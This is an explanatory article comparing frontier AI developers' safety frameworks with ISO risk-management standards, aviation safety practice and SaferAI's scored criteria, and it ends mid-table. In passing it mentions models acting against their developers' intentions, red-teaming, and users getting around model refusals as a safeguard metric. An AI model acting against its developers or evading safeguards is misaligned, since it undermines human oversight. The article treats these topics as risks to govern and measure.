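# Gap analyses of frontier AI safety frameworks against established risk-management standards

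## Frontier safety frameworks, risk-management standards and what a gap analysis does

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which a developer of the most capable AI models sets out how it will identify severe risks from those models, assess them and keep them within limits. A gap analysis compares a framework with a benchmark and lists what is missing. Most of the benchmarks come from outside AI, either from general risk-management standards or from the practice of industries like aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to learn from their accidents. Since 2024 several groups have made or proposed such comparisons, some in prose and others with letter grades or percentages.

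### What a framework contains

The research organisation METR introduced the idea of frontier safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September, calling it a Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI followed within months with its Preparedness Framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve of these frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

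Most frameworks have an "if-then" structure, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, calls it. If tests show that a model has reached a certain level of capability, called a capability threshold, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before going further. In version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, for example, a model crosses a threshold when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI has two tiers. A model at the "High" tier needs safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" tier needs them during development.

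Frontier safety frameworks most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, but they differ on other risks. Google DeepMind's also covers harmful manipulation and misalignment (roughly, a model acting against its developer's intentions), whereas Cohere's deals with malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code.

Some safeguards protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters that anyone would need to steal to run a copy. Others limit what users can get out of the model once it is available. The decision rules cover when the developer will hold back a release or stop training, and who inside the company decides. For these decisions, the Forum describes a second threshold, for acceptable deployment. Once a model has crossed a capability threshold, the developer has to judge whether its safeguards have reduced the remaining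 risk enough. The wording of this test tends to be loose. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon asks whether they "appropriately mitigate" it.

METR counted how many of the twelve frameworks contain each of nine elements:

| Element | Frameworks with it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Accountability arrangements | 12 |
| A policy for updating the framework | 12 |
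| Security of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Evaluations that draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

### From a voluntary promise to a legal duty

A summit in Seoul in May 2024 made frameworks common. Sixteen companies agreed there to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France. The framework was to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and describe what the company would do on reaching them. If no mitigation could keep a risk below its threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. Companies could define thresholds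 by model capabilities, by estimates of risk or in other ways, as long as it was possible to tell whether a model had breached them. They also promised to take account of international standards. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, lists six signatories with no framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI.

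Lawmakers then built on these frameworks. *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires a company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that trains a model with over 10²⁶ computing operations to write, publish and comply with a framework, and to review it at least once a year. If the company fails to comply with its own framework, the state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. In the European Union, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk can show compliance with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. One criterion is a set of measurable risk tiers, at least one of which the model has not yet reached. SB 53 has already inspired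 similar arrangements in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer.

SB 53 also mentions standards. A framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten matters, the first of which is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law names no particular standard and does not require conformity with one. On its plain wording, a developer that explained why it follows a standard only in part would have described its approach. Roughly speaking, gap analyses assess whether such an approach is any good.

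### ISO 31000

The most common benchmark is ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general risk-management standard. The current text, *Risk management — Guidelines* (2018), applies to any organisation and any type of risk. The first of its three parts sets out eight principles. Risk management should be integrated into all the organisation's activities, structured and comprehensive, customised, inclusive of stakeholders and responsive to change. It should also use the best available information, take account of human behaviour and culture, and improve continually.

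The second part is the "framework", which in ISO's vocabulary means the arrangements that make risk management part of how an organisation runs: leadership, roles, resources, implementation, evaluation and improvement. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a comparison led from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, calls it the "risk management system", which avoids confusion with developers' safety frameworks. This part already includes a gap analysis, because it calls for an organisation to evaluate its existing practices and any gaps in them, and then address those gaps.

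The third part is the process, which starts with setting the scope, context and criteria. The organisation decides which activities to assess and identifies the environment they take place in, then specifies how much risk, and of what type, it may take. From this it derives its risk criteria, which it uses to judge whether a risk is significant. For a developer worried about biological weapons, a criterion might be a maximum yearly probability that its model contributes to an attack killing more than a given number of people.

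Risk assessment comes next and has three steps. Identification means finding and describing the risks, including those whose sources the organisation does not control. The developer might list the risk that a novice gets expert guidance from the model, and the risk that a thief copies the weights and removes the safeguards. Analysis means working out how likely each event is, how bad the consequences would be and how well the existing controls work. ISO acknowledges that highly uncertain events with severe consequences are hard to quantify, and suggests using a combination of techniques for them. Evaluation means comparing the results with the criteria set at the start and deciding whether to do nothing further, carry out more analysis, keep the present controls, treat the risk or reconsider the organisation's objectives.

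To treat a risk, an organisation can drop the activity, remove the source, change the likelihood or the consequences, share the risk through insurance or contracts, or knowingly retain it. It then checks whether the treatment worked and whether the residual risk, the part that remains, is acceptable. If not, it treats the risk again. At every stage, the organisation monitors and reviews the process, with clear responsibilities, and communicates and consults with people inside and outside it. It also records and reports the process and its outcomes. The organisation can return to any earlier step when new information emerges.

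ISO 31000 does not set a limit on acceptable risk. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the objectives are the organisation's own. The standard accounts for harm to the public through the organisation's obligations and the views of stakeholders, which the organisation should consider when it sets its risk criteria. It also allows an organisation to take or increase a risk to pursue an opportunity. A developer could therefore follow every step carefully and still accept a risk that most outsiders would reject. A comparison with ISO 31000 can show whether a developer has stated a limit and reasoned from it, but not whether the limit is a good one.

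ISO 31000, *Risk management — Guidelines*, is also guidance, not a set of requirements. ISO states that organisations can compare their practices with it but cannot use it for certification. The standard will change soon, as comments on the committee draft of its third edition closed on 1 March 2026.

Two newer standards deal with AI in particular. ISO/IEC 23894 (*Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management*, 2023) has the same clause structure as ISO 31000 and adds AI-specific guidance where needed, along with annexes on common objectives, sources of risk and the life cycle of an AI system. Like ISO 31000, it offers guidance and sets no requirements. ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system*, 2023) does set requirements, for the policies and procedures by which an organisation governs its AI work as a whole. Risk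 management is only one component of these. The British standards body BSI, in *ISO/IEC 42001*, describes the standard as certifiable. A customer could thus learn something from a certificate about how a developer runs itself, but rather little about whether its capability thresholds make sense.

### The safety management system in aviation

Aviation provides a benchmark that puts more weight on the organisation. Annex 19 to the convention that governs international civil aviation requires airlines, airports and other service providers to run an organisation-wide safety management system (SMS). ICAO, the United Nations agency responsible for the annex, divides an SMS into four components and twelve elements, all of which apply to providers of any size. The names below come from an ICAO gap-analysis document on the UK Flight Safety Committee's website; ICAO has since adjusted some of the wording.

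| Component | Elements |
|---|---|
| Safety policy and objectives | Management commitment and responsibility; safety accountabilities; appointment of key safety personnel; coordination of emergency response planning; SMS documentation |
| Safety risk management | Hazard identification; safety risk assessment and mitigation |
| Safety assurance | Safety performance monitoring and measurement; management of change; continuous improvement of the SMS |
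| Safety promotion | Training and education; safety communication |

The latest revision, ICAO's *Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2026), became applicable on 26 November 2026.

Only the two elements under safety risk management deal with finding and reducing particular hazards. The other ten cover accountability, emergency response, how the organisation checks its own performance and whether staff know what to do. The choice of benchmark therefore partly determines the result of a gap analysis. A developer with careful capability tests but no emergency plan or safety training would compare fairly well with ISO's process but poorly with an SMS.

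### Mappings, checklists and maturity ratings

The rest depends on how the analyst records the comparison. Suppose a developer promises "regular review" in its framework and writes nothing more on the subject.

In an unscored mapping, the analyst sets a developer's promise, such as one to review its framework regularly, beside the matching clause of the standard and describes the difference. Under ISO 31000, an organisation should adapt its arrangements as circumstances change and continually improve their suitability, adequacy and effectiveness. Regular review partly meets the provision on adapting but not the one on improvement, because a company can review a document every year without finding out whether it works. Ziosi and colleagues make much the same point about the updating sections in real frameworks. An unscored mapping keeps this detail but does not rank developers.

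With a checklist, the analyst records only whether a framework contains an element, and gives the developer a tick if it does. METR's table works this way in practice, although METR compiled it to describe the frameworks and not to judge them. All twelve developers have a tick for updating. Two readers using a checklist will usually agree, but a vague sentence counts for as much as a detailed procedure.

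A maturity rating grades how fully the developer has worked out the element. A well-established model from aviation, the evaluation tool of the Safety Management International Collaboration Group (SM ICG), has four grades: present, suitable, operating and effective. The promise of regular review is present. To count as suitable, it would probably need to set an interval and name events that trigger an earlier review, both matched to how fast models change. (Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026, according to METR's *Published company policies*.) An assessor would want dated records of completed reviews before rating it operating, and some sign that the reviews found faults and led to repairs before rating it effective. Someone who has only the published text can rarely rate an element above suitable. The rating separates thin promises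 from full ones, but every step of the scale requires a judgement call. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI use this type of rating, with 65 weighted criteria that produce a percentage score.

The main published analyses and proposals, by date:

- 2024: Titus proposes nine high-level criteria, such as clarity and robustness, without applying them.
- 2024: Alaga and colleagues, in a rubric from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), propose seven criteria with grades from A to F, also without applying them.
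- August 2024: METR publishes the first version of its unscored survey of common elements; the twelve-framework version dates from December 2025.
- 2024: The Frontier Model Forum describes the components of frameworks, without scores.
- 2025: The UK AI Safety Institute describes emerging practice in frameworks, without scores.
- October 2025: Ziosi and colleagues map five developers' frameworks onto ISO and related standards, without scores.
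- 2025: Stelling and colleagues score twelve frameworks.
- July 2026: The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the latest edition of a recurring index, grades developers' safety practices more broadly, frameworks included.

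## Comparing the texts with ISO standards, without scores

The main unscored comparison is an October 2025 research memo by Ziosi and colleagues. They compared five developers' frameworks with international standards and used the differences to recommend what a future standard for frontier AI should contain. Because they were writing for the people who draft standards, they looked for gaps in both the frameworks and the standards. They found that developers leave out some things that ISO considers basic, and that the standards lack some useful practices that developers came up with themselves.

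### The frameworks and the standards

The five frameworks are the 2025 versions from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. Ziosi and colleagues chose them because they were among the oldest and most established, and note that the choice implies no judgement of their quality. Some developers had already revised their frameworks by December 2025, when METR updated its survey. The examples below describe the versions used in the memo.

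The benchmark is mainly ISO 31000 and its AI counterpart, ISO/IEC 23894. Both are general, so the memo also draws on two documents about safety. ISO/IEC Guide 51 (*Safety aspects*, 2014) advises committees on how to cover safety in standards for products or systems. ISO 14971 (*Medical devices*, 2019) sets out how medical device manufacturers must manage risk. The definitions come from ISO 31073, a vocabulary that India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022). The memo makes little use of ISO/IEC 42001 and similar management-system standards.

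These standards define risk differently. ISO 31073 and ISO 31000 define it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and that effect can be good or bad. Guide 51 and ISO 14971 define it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, where harm means injury to people or damage to property or the environment. If a developer doesn't know whether its safety tests will delay a product launch, the possible delay is a risk under ISO 31000, since the launch is an objective, but not under Guide 51.

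The definitions also lead to different limits. Under ISO 31073, an organisation bases its risk criteria on its own objectives and circumstances, though it can also take them from laws or standards. Under ISO/IEC Guide 51, a risk is tolerable if people accept it in a given context, based on society's current values. ISO 14971 falls between the two. A manufacturer must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the standard doesn't specify an acceptable level.

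*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the memo, keeps ISO 31000's sequence of steps but gives Guide 51 priority on content, because Guide 51 deals with harm to people. It also drops two of ISO 31000's responses to risk (transferring it to someone else and accepting it) because neither reduces the harm.

The memo has 23 authors, mostly from universities, think tanks and standards organisations. Three of them, James Gealy, Daniel Kossack and Simeon Campos, list SaferAI as their affiliation. SaferAI also produced the scored assessment by Stelling and colleagues, so the two comparisons are not fully independent.

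### Responsibility and resources

The memo begins with the risk management system, its term for the arrangements that surround the risk management process. Under ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894, top management is accountable for managing risk, and a separate oversight body is accountable for checking how management does so. Developers usually name a person or group for these roles. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decided together whether certain measures were sufficient. The officer also shared plans with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the board's members. OpenAI gave the oversight role to its board's Safety and Security Committee.

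Most of the frameworks include few or no specifics about resources. ISO expects an organisation to allocate enough people and money for risk management, and without them a named officer may be unable to do much. Developers also keep considerable discretion over what they disclose. OpenAI, for example, promised to publish information about its tests and safeguards when a model exceeded a high-risk threshold, but reserved the right to redact or summarise it for security or to protect intellectual property. Ziosi and colleagues recommend clear rules for redactions and for when a developer must bring in outside experts.

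The standards give little guidance on how to divide responsibility in companies as different as those developing frontier AI. It is the main product of Anthropic and OpenAI, but only one business among many at Google, Microsoft and Meta. The standards also give little guidance for a company that both develops a model and deploys it in its own products.

### Thresholds without likelihood or severity

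ISO/IEC 23894 lists what an organisation should decide when it sets its risk criteria, including how it will define and measure consequences and likelihood, how it will use them to determine the level of risk, and how it will account for several risks that occur together or in sequence. Developers use thresholds as their criteria and mostly define them by capabilities. Anthropic's threshold for weapons, for example, describes the help a model could give, but not how likely anyone is to use that help in an attack or how many people might die.

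The central finding of Ziosi and colleagues' memo is that developers often fail to connect their thresholds explicitly to likelihood and severity, or to explain how they determined these. Meta was a partial exception because it defined its thresholds by outcomes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes that frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds, in contrast to aviation and nuclear power.

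Aviation safety limits combine severity and likelihood. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) classifies aircraft system failures by the severity of their effects and sets a maximum probability for each class. The figures below come from *AC 25.1309-1B*, the FAA's current guidance on the subject.

| Class of failure | Typical effect on people | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
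|---|---|---|
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

Ziosi and colleagues cite the last row as a limit of less than one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. The limit actually applies separately to each catastrophic failure condition, meaning each way the systems could fail catastrophically, and the FAA states that its figures are not goals for the accident rate.

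The number goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to the aircraft's systems. This gave them a limit of one per 10 million hours for all such failures together. Checking the total directly proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and allotted each an equal share:

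10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The assumption of a hundred conditions is rough, but an engineer can see where the limit came from and dispute a particular step, which isn't possible with a capability threshold that has no derivation. It's also hard to tell whether two such thresholds represent the same amount of risk. OpenAI's "High" tier covers several types of risk, and a High model in biology might be much more or much less dangerous than a High model in cybersecurity.

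But developers could not simply copy the aviation method. The FAA applies its numbers only to hazards that are "statistically controllable", for which engineers can estimate component failure rates, often from service records. Its definition of external events excludes sabotage and other intentional acts, whereas many scenarios in frontier safety frameworks involve people who intend harm. Even in aviation, meeting the numerical target isn't enough, because the FAA as a rule allows no single failure to be catastrophic, however improbable, and expects engineering judgement alongside the calculations.

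Ziosi and colleagues also allow thresholds without numbers, but they recommend that developers explain why they chose a qualitative or quantitative threshold, how they dealt with uncertainty, and what severity and likelihood the threshold corresponds to. Such explanations were rare in the five frameworks. Anthropic gave one of the fullest, stating that it had modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. This explains why Anthropic uses a series of levels, but not why each level begins where it does.

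ISO also expects an organisation to establish a system's purpose and context before setting criteria. This is difficult for a general-purpose model, which has no single intended use, and the memo does not settle how a developer should do it. The context is well defined when a developer uses a model inside its own company, and this internal use can itself create severe risks. For models available to the public, a developer can learn something about the context from customer contracts and from monitoring after release.

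### Starting from a list of risks

Most of the frameworks contain no process for risk identification as ISO defines it. The developer starts with a fixed list of risks and describes how it will test for them.

Some developers explain how they chose which risks to list. OpenAI included a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Meta's conditions were similar but did not include measurability. A company understandably wants risks it can test for, but OpenAI's conditions would exclude a serious risk that nobody yet knows how to measure, and perhaps also a harm that builds up slowly and that people could in principle undo. Under ISO 31000, an organisation should consider the limits of its knowledge and the reliability of its information. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers tend not to mention either, even though the risks can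 be very uncertain.

The condition "net new" also introduces the notion of marginal risk, which is the risk a model poses compared with a baseline. OpenAI explicitly assessed marginal risk, and Microsoft appeared to do so too. The size of the marginal risk can depend heavily on the baseline. Suppose a rival has already released a model that helps novices make a pathogen. A second such model adds little risk compared with today's world, but may add a lot compared with the world before either release. The memo therefore recommends that developers define marginal risk and name the baseline.

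OpenAI and Microsoft both called their assessments "holistic" without explaining what this involved. Meta did more to look for unfamiliar risks, using workshops with outside experts and threat modelling, in which analysts work out how different actors might use a model to cause a catastrophe. It also used red-teaming, where testers try to make a model misbehave, both to find new risks and to check whether safeguards work. Ziosi and colleagues accept the use of one technique for both purposes, but want developers to specify what it contributes to each.

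More specialised standards cover the techniques that the general ones don't go into. One covers hazard and operability studies, and another covers fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from an accident and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Researchers have hardly explored whether these techniques work for frontier AI, especially for discovering new risks.

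### Model evaluation and risk evaluation

AI researchers and ISO use the word "evaluation" differently. AI researchers use "model evaluation" for a test of what a model can do, such as a set of virology questions. In ISO's terms, this test is part of risk analysis. Risk evaluation is the later step of comparing the result with the organisation's criteria, which a developer could skip even after running hundreds of model evaluations.

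Before it can make that comparison, an organisation has to turn the results of its analysis into an estimate of likelihood and severity. Suppose a model correctly answers 70% of a set of questions about failed virology experiments. To estimate the risk from this figure, the developer would have to estimate how many people want to make a pathogen, how often a lack of such advice stops them, how often the safeguards would keep them from getting it, and how many people would die if one of them succeeded. Ziosi and colleagues found that the frameworks tend to leave unclear how test results relate to risk. When a developer uses several kinds of evidence, it's often unclear how much each one counts.

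ISO advises combining techniques, but the five developers relied mainly on model evaluations. Several mentioned threat modelling but rarely disclosed the resulting threat models. Some, including Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, considered how well existing safeguards work, as ISO 31000 recommends.

The memo also raises a problem with reusing earlier results. Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer can draw on the analysis of a similar device, but only after systematically examining how the differences between the two devices could lead to hazardous situations. Meta used comparable models to guide which tests it ran, and Anthropic gave a model a full assessment only if it was notably more capable than earlier ones. It is unclear whether either company examined the differences as ISO 14971 requires.

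To evaluate risk, developers usually compare a model's capabilities with the threshold. Meta tied the result to one of three outcomes: stop development, do not release, or release. Anthropic provided for further assessment if it could not show that a model was below a threshold. Under Guide 51, an organisation reduces a risk and evaluates it again, repeating this until the risk is tolerable. Microsoft did something similar when it decided on deployment, comparing its evaluations from before and after it applied safeguards. The first evaluation helps a developer decide which safeguards a model needs, and the second helps it decide whether the model is fit for release with them.

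ISO expects an organisation to record the outcome of a risk evaluation, communicate it and have it validated at an appropriate level. Several developers required review by senior staff, but they rarely described what evidence the reviewers would examine, how they would compare it with the thresholds or what they would do if it was insufficient. Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that companies may document these details internally.

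### Safeguards and the risk that remains

Under ISO 31000, an organisation should justify its choice of risk treatment and plan how to carry it out. The developers listed many safeguards, and Anthropic attached a defined set to each of its safety levels, but they rarely explained how they would implement them. OpenAI was an exception, with a plan for choosing safeguards and establishing whether they were sufficient. Meta assessed residual risk before deciding on release, and Microsoft required, among other conditions for deployment, that a model's marginal benefits outweigh any residual risk. Ziosi and colleagues want every developer to have a procedure for residual risk, and any developer that weighs this risk against benefits to explain how it does so.

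ISO/IEC Guide 51 also ranks types of safeguard, with inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last. Safe design ranks first because it is likely to stay effective, whereas even a well-designed guard can fail and people may ignore instructions. Developers instead group their safeguards by whether they make deployment safer or protect the model from theft. Under Guide 51, a filter that blocks dangerous answers would count as a guard, while leaving dangerous material out of the training data would be closer to inherently safe design. A developer that had to use this ranking would need to explain why it relied on a filter.

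### What developers do that the standards lack

Incident reporting is one practice on which developers are ahead of the general standards. Microsoft's channels for reporting breaches of its framework also handled serious incidents, and Anthropic had a separate procedure for such incidents. Ziosi and colleagues found that ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51 do not explicitly address incident reporting. Standards for particular industries may go further. ISO 14971 has a clause on collecting, reviewing and acting on information about a medical device after production.

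Another is testing by outsiders. ISO 31000 covers consultation, in which people give feedback that may influence a decision. OpenAI went further by providing for third-party evaluations and stress-testing, in which outsiders examine the model or try to break its safeguards. Risk-management standards rarely include such testing, and the memo calls it crucial for frontier AI. Unlike an expert who only comments on a report, an outside tester doesn't depend on the developer's own tests and may find something the developer missed.

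Developers have also worked out when a model needs closer assessment. Fully assessing every risk for every model would take a lot of time, so Anthropic began with an initial assessment and did a comprehensive one only where the results warranted it. Microsoft looked for leading indicators, early signs that a model might have a high-risk capability, and ran deeper tests if it found any. Guide 51 gives detailed guidance on analysing risks but doesn't cover preliminary indicators like these.

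People often use a language model inside other software, called scaffolding, that lets it use tools or work through a long task in steps. A model may do much better with scaffolding, so testing the model alone can miss capabilities that customers will soon have. Google DeepMind therefore added scaffolding and other aids in some of its tests, to measure the systems that people would probably build. Meta assessed whether risks would stay within its thresholds if it released the model as planned. Ziosi and colleagues had not seen either practice in the risk-management standards for AI. The frameworks also contain safeguards that rarely appear in ISO/IEC 23894, such as staged release, which gives the rest of society time to prepare, and filters against misuse.

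Some of these omissions are deliberate. ISO 31000 is meant for any organisation and prescribes no techniques. ISO/IEC Guide 51 describes a system in which basic standards cover general concepts and product standards add the details, which may be why the general standards don't cover scaffolding. Frontier AI doesn't have a product standard yet. The pace of revision may be the harder problem. ISO reviews its standards every five years and IEC, its partner organisation for electrical technology, every three to twelve, whereas Anthropic has revised its policy several times in 2026.

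### Reading without grading

An earlier, scored comparison helps show what analysts gain by leaving out scores. In 2023 the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge, scored AI companies' safety policies against UK government guidance. Anthropic got 82% and Amazon 58%. Anthropic did particularly well on "responsible capability scaling" because it was the only company with a published policy on it.

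Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024), at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, then read that policy closely in *Responsible Scaling* and chose not to quantify their judgements. The government had listed 27 practices for responsible scaling. Four researchers each picked six they considered essential, kept those that at least two of them had picked, and merged two about thresholds, which left seven. They praised Anthropic's commitment to pause development if safeguards were not ready, but found its thresholds too vague to verify. One threshold was a "significant increase" in the risk of catastrophic misuse, and experts could easily disagree about whether a model had reached it.

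Anderson-Samways and colleagues then compared another threshold with limits from other industries. Anthropic's provisional fourth safety level began when AI became the primary source of risk in an area like biological weapons, which they took to mean that the risk from AI would equal the risk from everything else. By one estimate, the chance of a bioweapons disaster that kills more than a thousand people without any help from AI is above 1% a year. The loosest limit they found in other industries for events with at least a thousand deaths was 0.01% a year, about a hundred times lower.

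The threshold would also change with the baseline. If the risk without AI rose to 10% a year, the risk from AI would have to reach 10% before the fourth level applied. Anderson-Samways and colleagues therefore recommended an absolute limit on the risk that AI adds, though they called their own figures very tentative.

The memo by Ziosi and colleagues also assigns no scores. They can credit Microsoft for comparing risk before and after safeguards, for example, and don't have to decide how many points that deserves. An unscored mapping can also show faults in both the frameworks and the standard, whereas a scale that measures developers against a standard can't record faults in the standard.

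However, the memo is imprecise about how common each gap is. It uses words like "most", "some" and "rarely", and with five frameworks "most" could mean three or four. It has no table showing which developers have which element. Ziosi and colleagues also don't describe a procedure for reading the texts, such as having two people assess each one separately, so another team could not repeat the exercise and compare results. The examples help, but they often illustrate good practice, and the memo doesn't always identify which of the other companies fell short.

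The memo also doesn't separate the gaps that developers could close now from those that nobody knows how to close. In the 2026 follow-up, Ziosi and colleagues sort problems by whether they come from a lack of scientific consensus, a conflict with established risk management or poor implementation. A developer that doesn't commit staff and money to risk management presumably has an implementation problem. Estimating the probability of a biological attack is at least partly a scientific problem, and it makes less sense to criticise a developer for not doing it if no one else can either.

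Without grades, it's also difficult to tell whether a new version of a framework is better overall than the last. Regulators or investors comparing two companies would have to weigh the differences themselves. Stelling and colleagues do this for them by grading each framework against the same fixed criteria.

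## SaferAI's 65 criteria and how they become a percentage

Stelling and colleagues assessed the twelve frameworks that METR surveyed. They marked each one against 65 criteria and used fixed weights to combine the marks into a percentage. The figures below come from the 2026 revision of their work, which they first posted in December 2025.

### The benchmark

The criteria come from an earlier SaferAI proposal, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), rather than directly from ISO 31000 or any other official standard. The proposal describes how a developer could manage severe risks with methods from nuclear power, aviation and finance. Siméon Campos, Henry Papadatos and Malcolm Murray worked on both papers. A framework's score therefore measures how closely the framework matches SaferAI's own account of good practice.

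In probabilistic risk assessment, nuclear and aviation engineers combine fault trees with event trees, which trace what could follow from an initial failure, and estimate how likely each path is. Campos and colleagues want developers to similarly break a scenario such as a cyberattack into steps and estimate the probability of each. Their governance proposals draw more on the practices of banks and listed companies, and include a board risk committee and internal auditors who report to the board rather than to the managers whose work they check.

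The developer starts by setting a risk tolerance, preferably as a probability and a severity per year. For harms that are hard to quantify, the developer can describe a scenario in words and limit its probability. One example in the proposal is a chance of no more than 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Campos and colleagues believe regulators should in principle set the tolerance, through democratic processes, as the FAA does for aircraft. Until that happens, they want developers to set their own, consult the public about it and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries.

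A developer cannot directly measure a model's yearly probability of causing a disaster, so it translates a tolerance of this kind into measurable thresholds for two kinds of indicator. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a proxy for the level of risk. It is usually a capability, such as the model's score on a set of hacking tasks, but it can also track something outside the model, such as how often criminals use language models. A key control indicator (KCI) measures how well the safeguards work.

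The proposal has KCIs for three types of safeguard. Containment measures protect the model from theft. Deployment measures limit misuse, and one possible KCI is the number of conversations per month in which users get around the model's refusals. Assurance processes are for models that could cause serious harm by themselves. Once a model has dangerous capabilities, its developer can no longer argue that it is too weak to do damage, so the developer needs positive evidence that it won't. Campos and colleagues acknowledged that in early 2025 nobody had shown an assurance process that gave strong guarantees for large language models.

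Each KRI threshold is paired with a KCI threshold. If a model reaches the KRI threshold, the safeguards must meet the KCI threshold, and if they can't, the developer pauses development until they do. The developer uses risk modelling to show that each pair keeps the risk within the tolerance.

Campos and colleagues recommend doing most of this before the final training run. Some safeguards, especially those against theft, take a long time to build, and a company that leaves the analysis until just before a release will be under commercial pressure to cut it short. During training, the developer then mainly has to measure the KRIs and search for risks that the earlier modelling missed.

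### A pair of thresholds with numbers

Suppose a developer decides to accept at most a 1% chance per year that its model causes more than $500 million in damage. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Its analysts expect criminals to make 20 attempts a year to use the model in a cyberattack on that scale. Experts estimate that a model able to solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks would raise each attempt's chance of success by half a percentage point. Without safeguards, the model would add

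20 × 0.005 = 0.1 attacks per year

This is roughly a 10% chance per year, or ten times the tolerance. If *b* is the share of attempts that get past the safeguards, the developer needs

20 × 0.005 × *b* ≤ 0.01, so *b* ≤ 0.10

The KRI threshold is a score of 60% on the hacking tasks. The KCI threshold is that at most 10% of attempts get past the safeguards, which the developer could check by paying testers to try to bypass them.

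The next model solves 80% of the tasks, and the experts now put its effect at two percentage points per attempt. The tolerance hasn't changed, so the safeguards may let through only 2.5% of attempts:

| Score on the hacking tasks (KRI) | Added chance of success per attempt | Largest share of attempts that may get through (KCI) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.5 percentage points | 10% |
| 80% | 2 percentage points | 2.5% |

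If the developer's best safeguards let through 5%, the risk from the second model is 20 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 2% a year. This is twice the tolerance, so the developer has to stop. It could improve its safeguards or settle for a weaker model. With the same safeguards, a model could add at most one percentage point to an attempt's chance of success and stay within the tolerance.

Any two of tolerance, capability and safeguards determine the third. Campos and colleagues note that in practice developers have few safeguards against the gravest risks, so they can mainly vary capability. The developer could also solve its problem by raising the tolerance from 1% to 2%. But if it had published the 1% figure, outsiders would notice the change, which is one reason Stelling and colleagues give for wanting an explicit tolerance.

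The tolerance can also be divided among the different ways the model could cause damage. In the example, all of it goes to cyberattacks by criminals. If the developer reserved half of it for other sources of damage, the first model's safeguards could let through only 5% of attempts instead of 10%.

The weakest number in the example is the model's effect on an attempt's chance of success. Campos and colleagues suggest getting such numbers from a Delphi survey, in which experts answer separately over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers in between. For example, the experts could work out which task a model would have to complete to raise a cybercrime group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by ten percentage points. A set of such tasks would make a better KRI than an ordinary benchmark because its scores would correspond to known changes in real-world risk.

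Researchers have since tried to put this into practice. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out six steps for estimating how often an attack begins, how likely it is to succeed and how much harm it does. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) starts from the risk without AI, then adds the effect of a model based on the model's results on two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), human experts and language models simulating experts both helped map those results to probabilities.

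A central step in the benchmark is to show that a KCI threshold keeps risk below the tolerance. When Campos and colleagues published the benchmark, they acknowledged that existing methods could not show this rigorously.

### From the benchmark to 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues divided the benchmark into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total score.

| Dimension | Areas, with their weight in the dimension | Criteria |
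|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known risks 40%; unknown risks 20%; risk modelling 40% | 9 |
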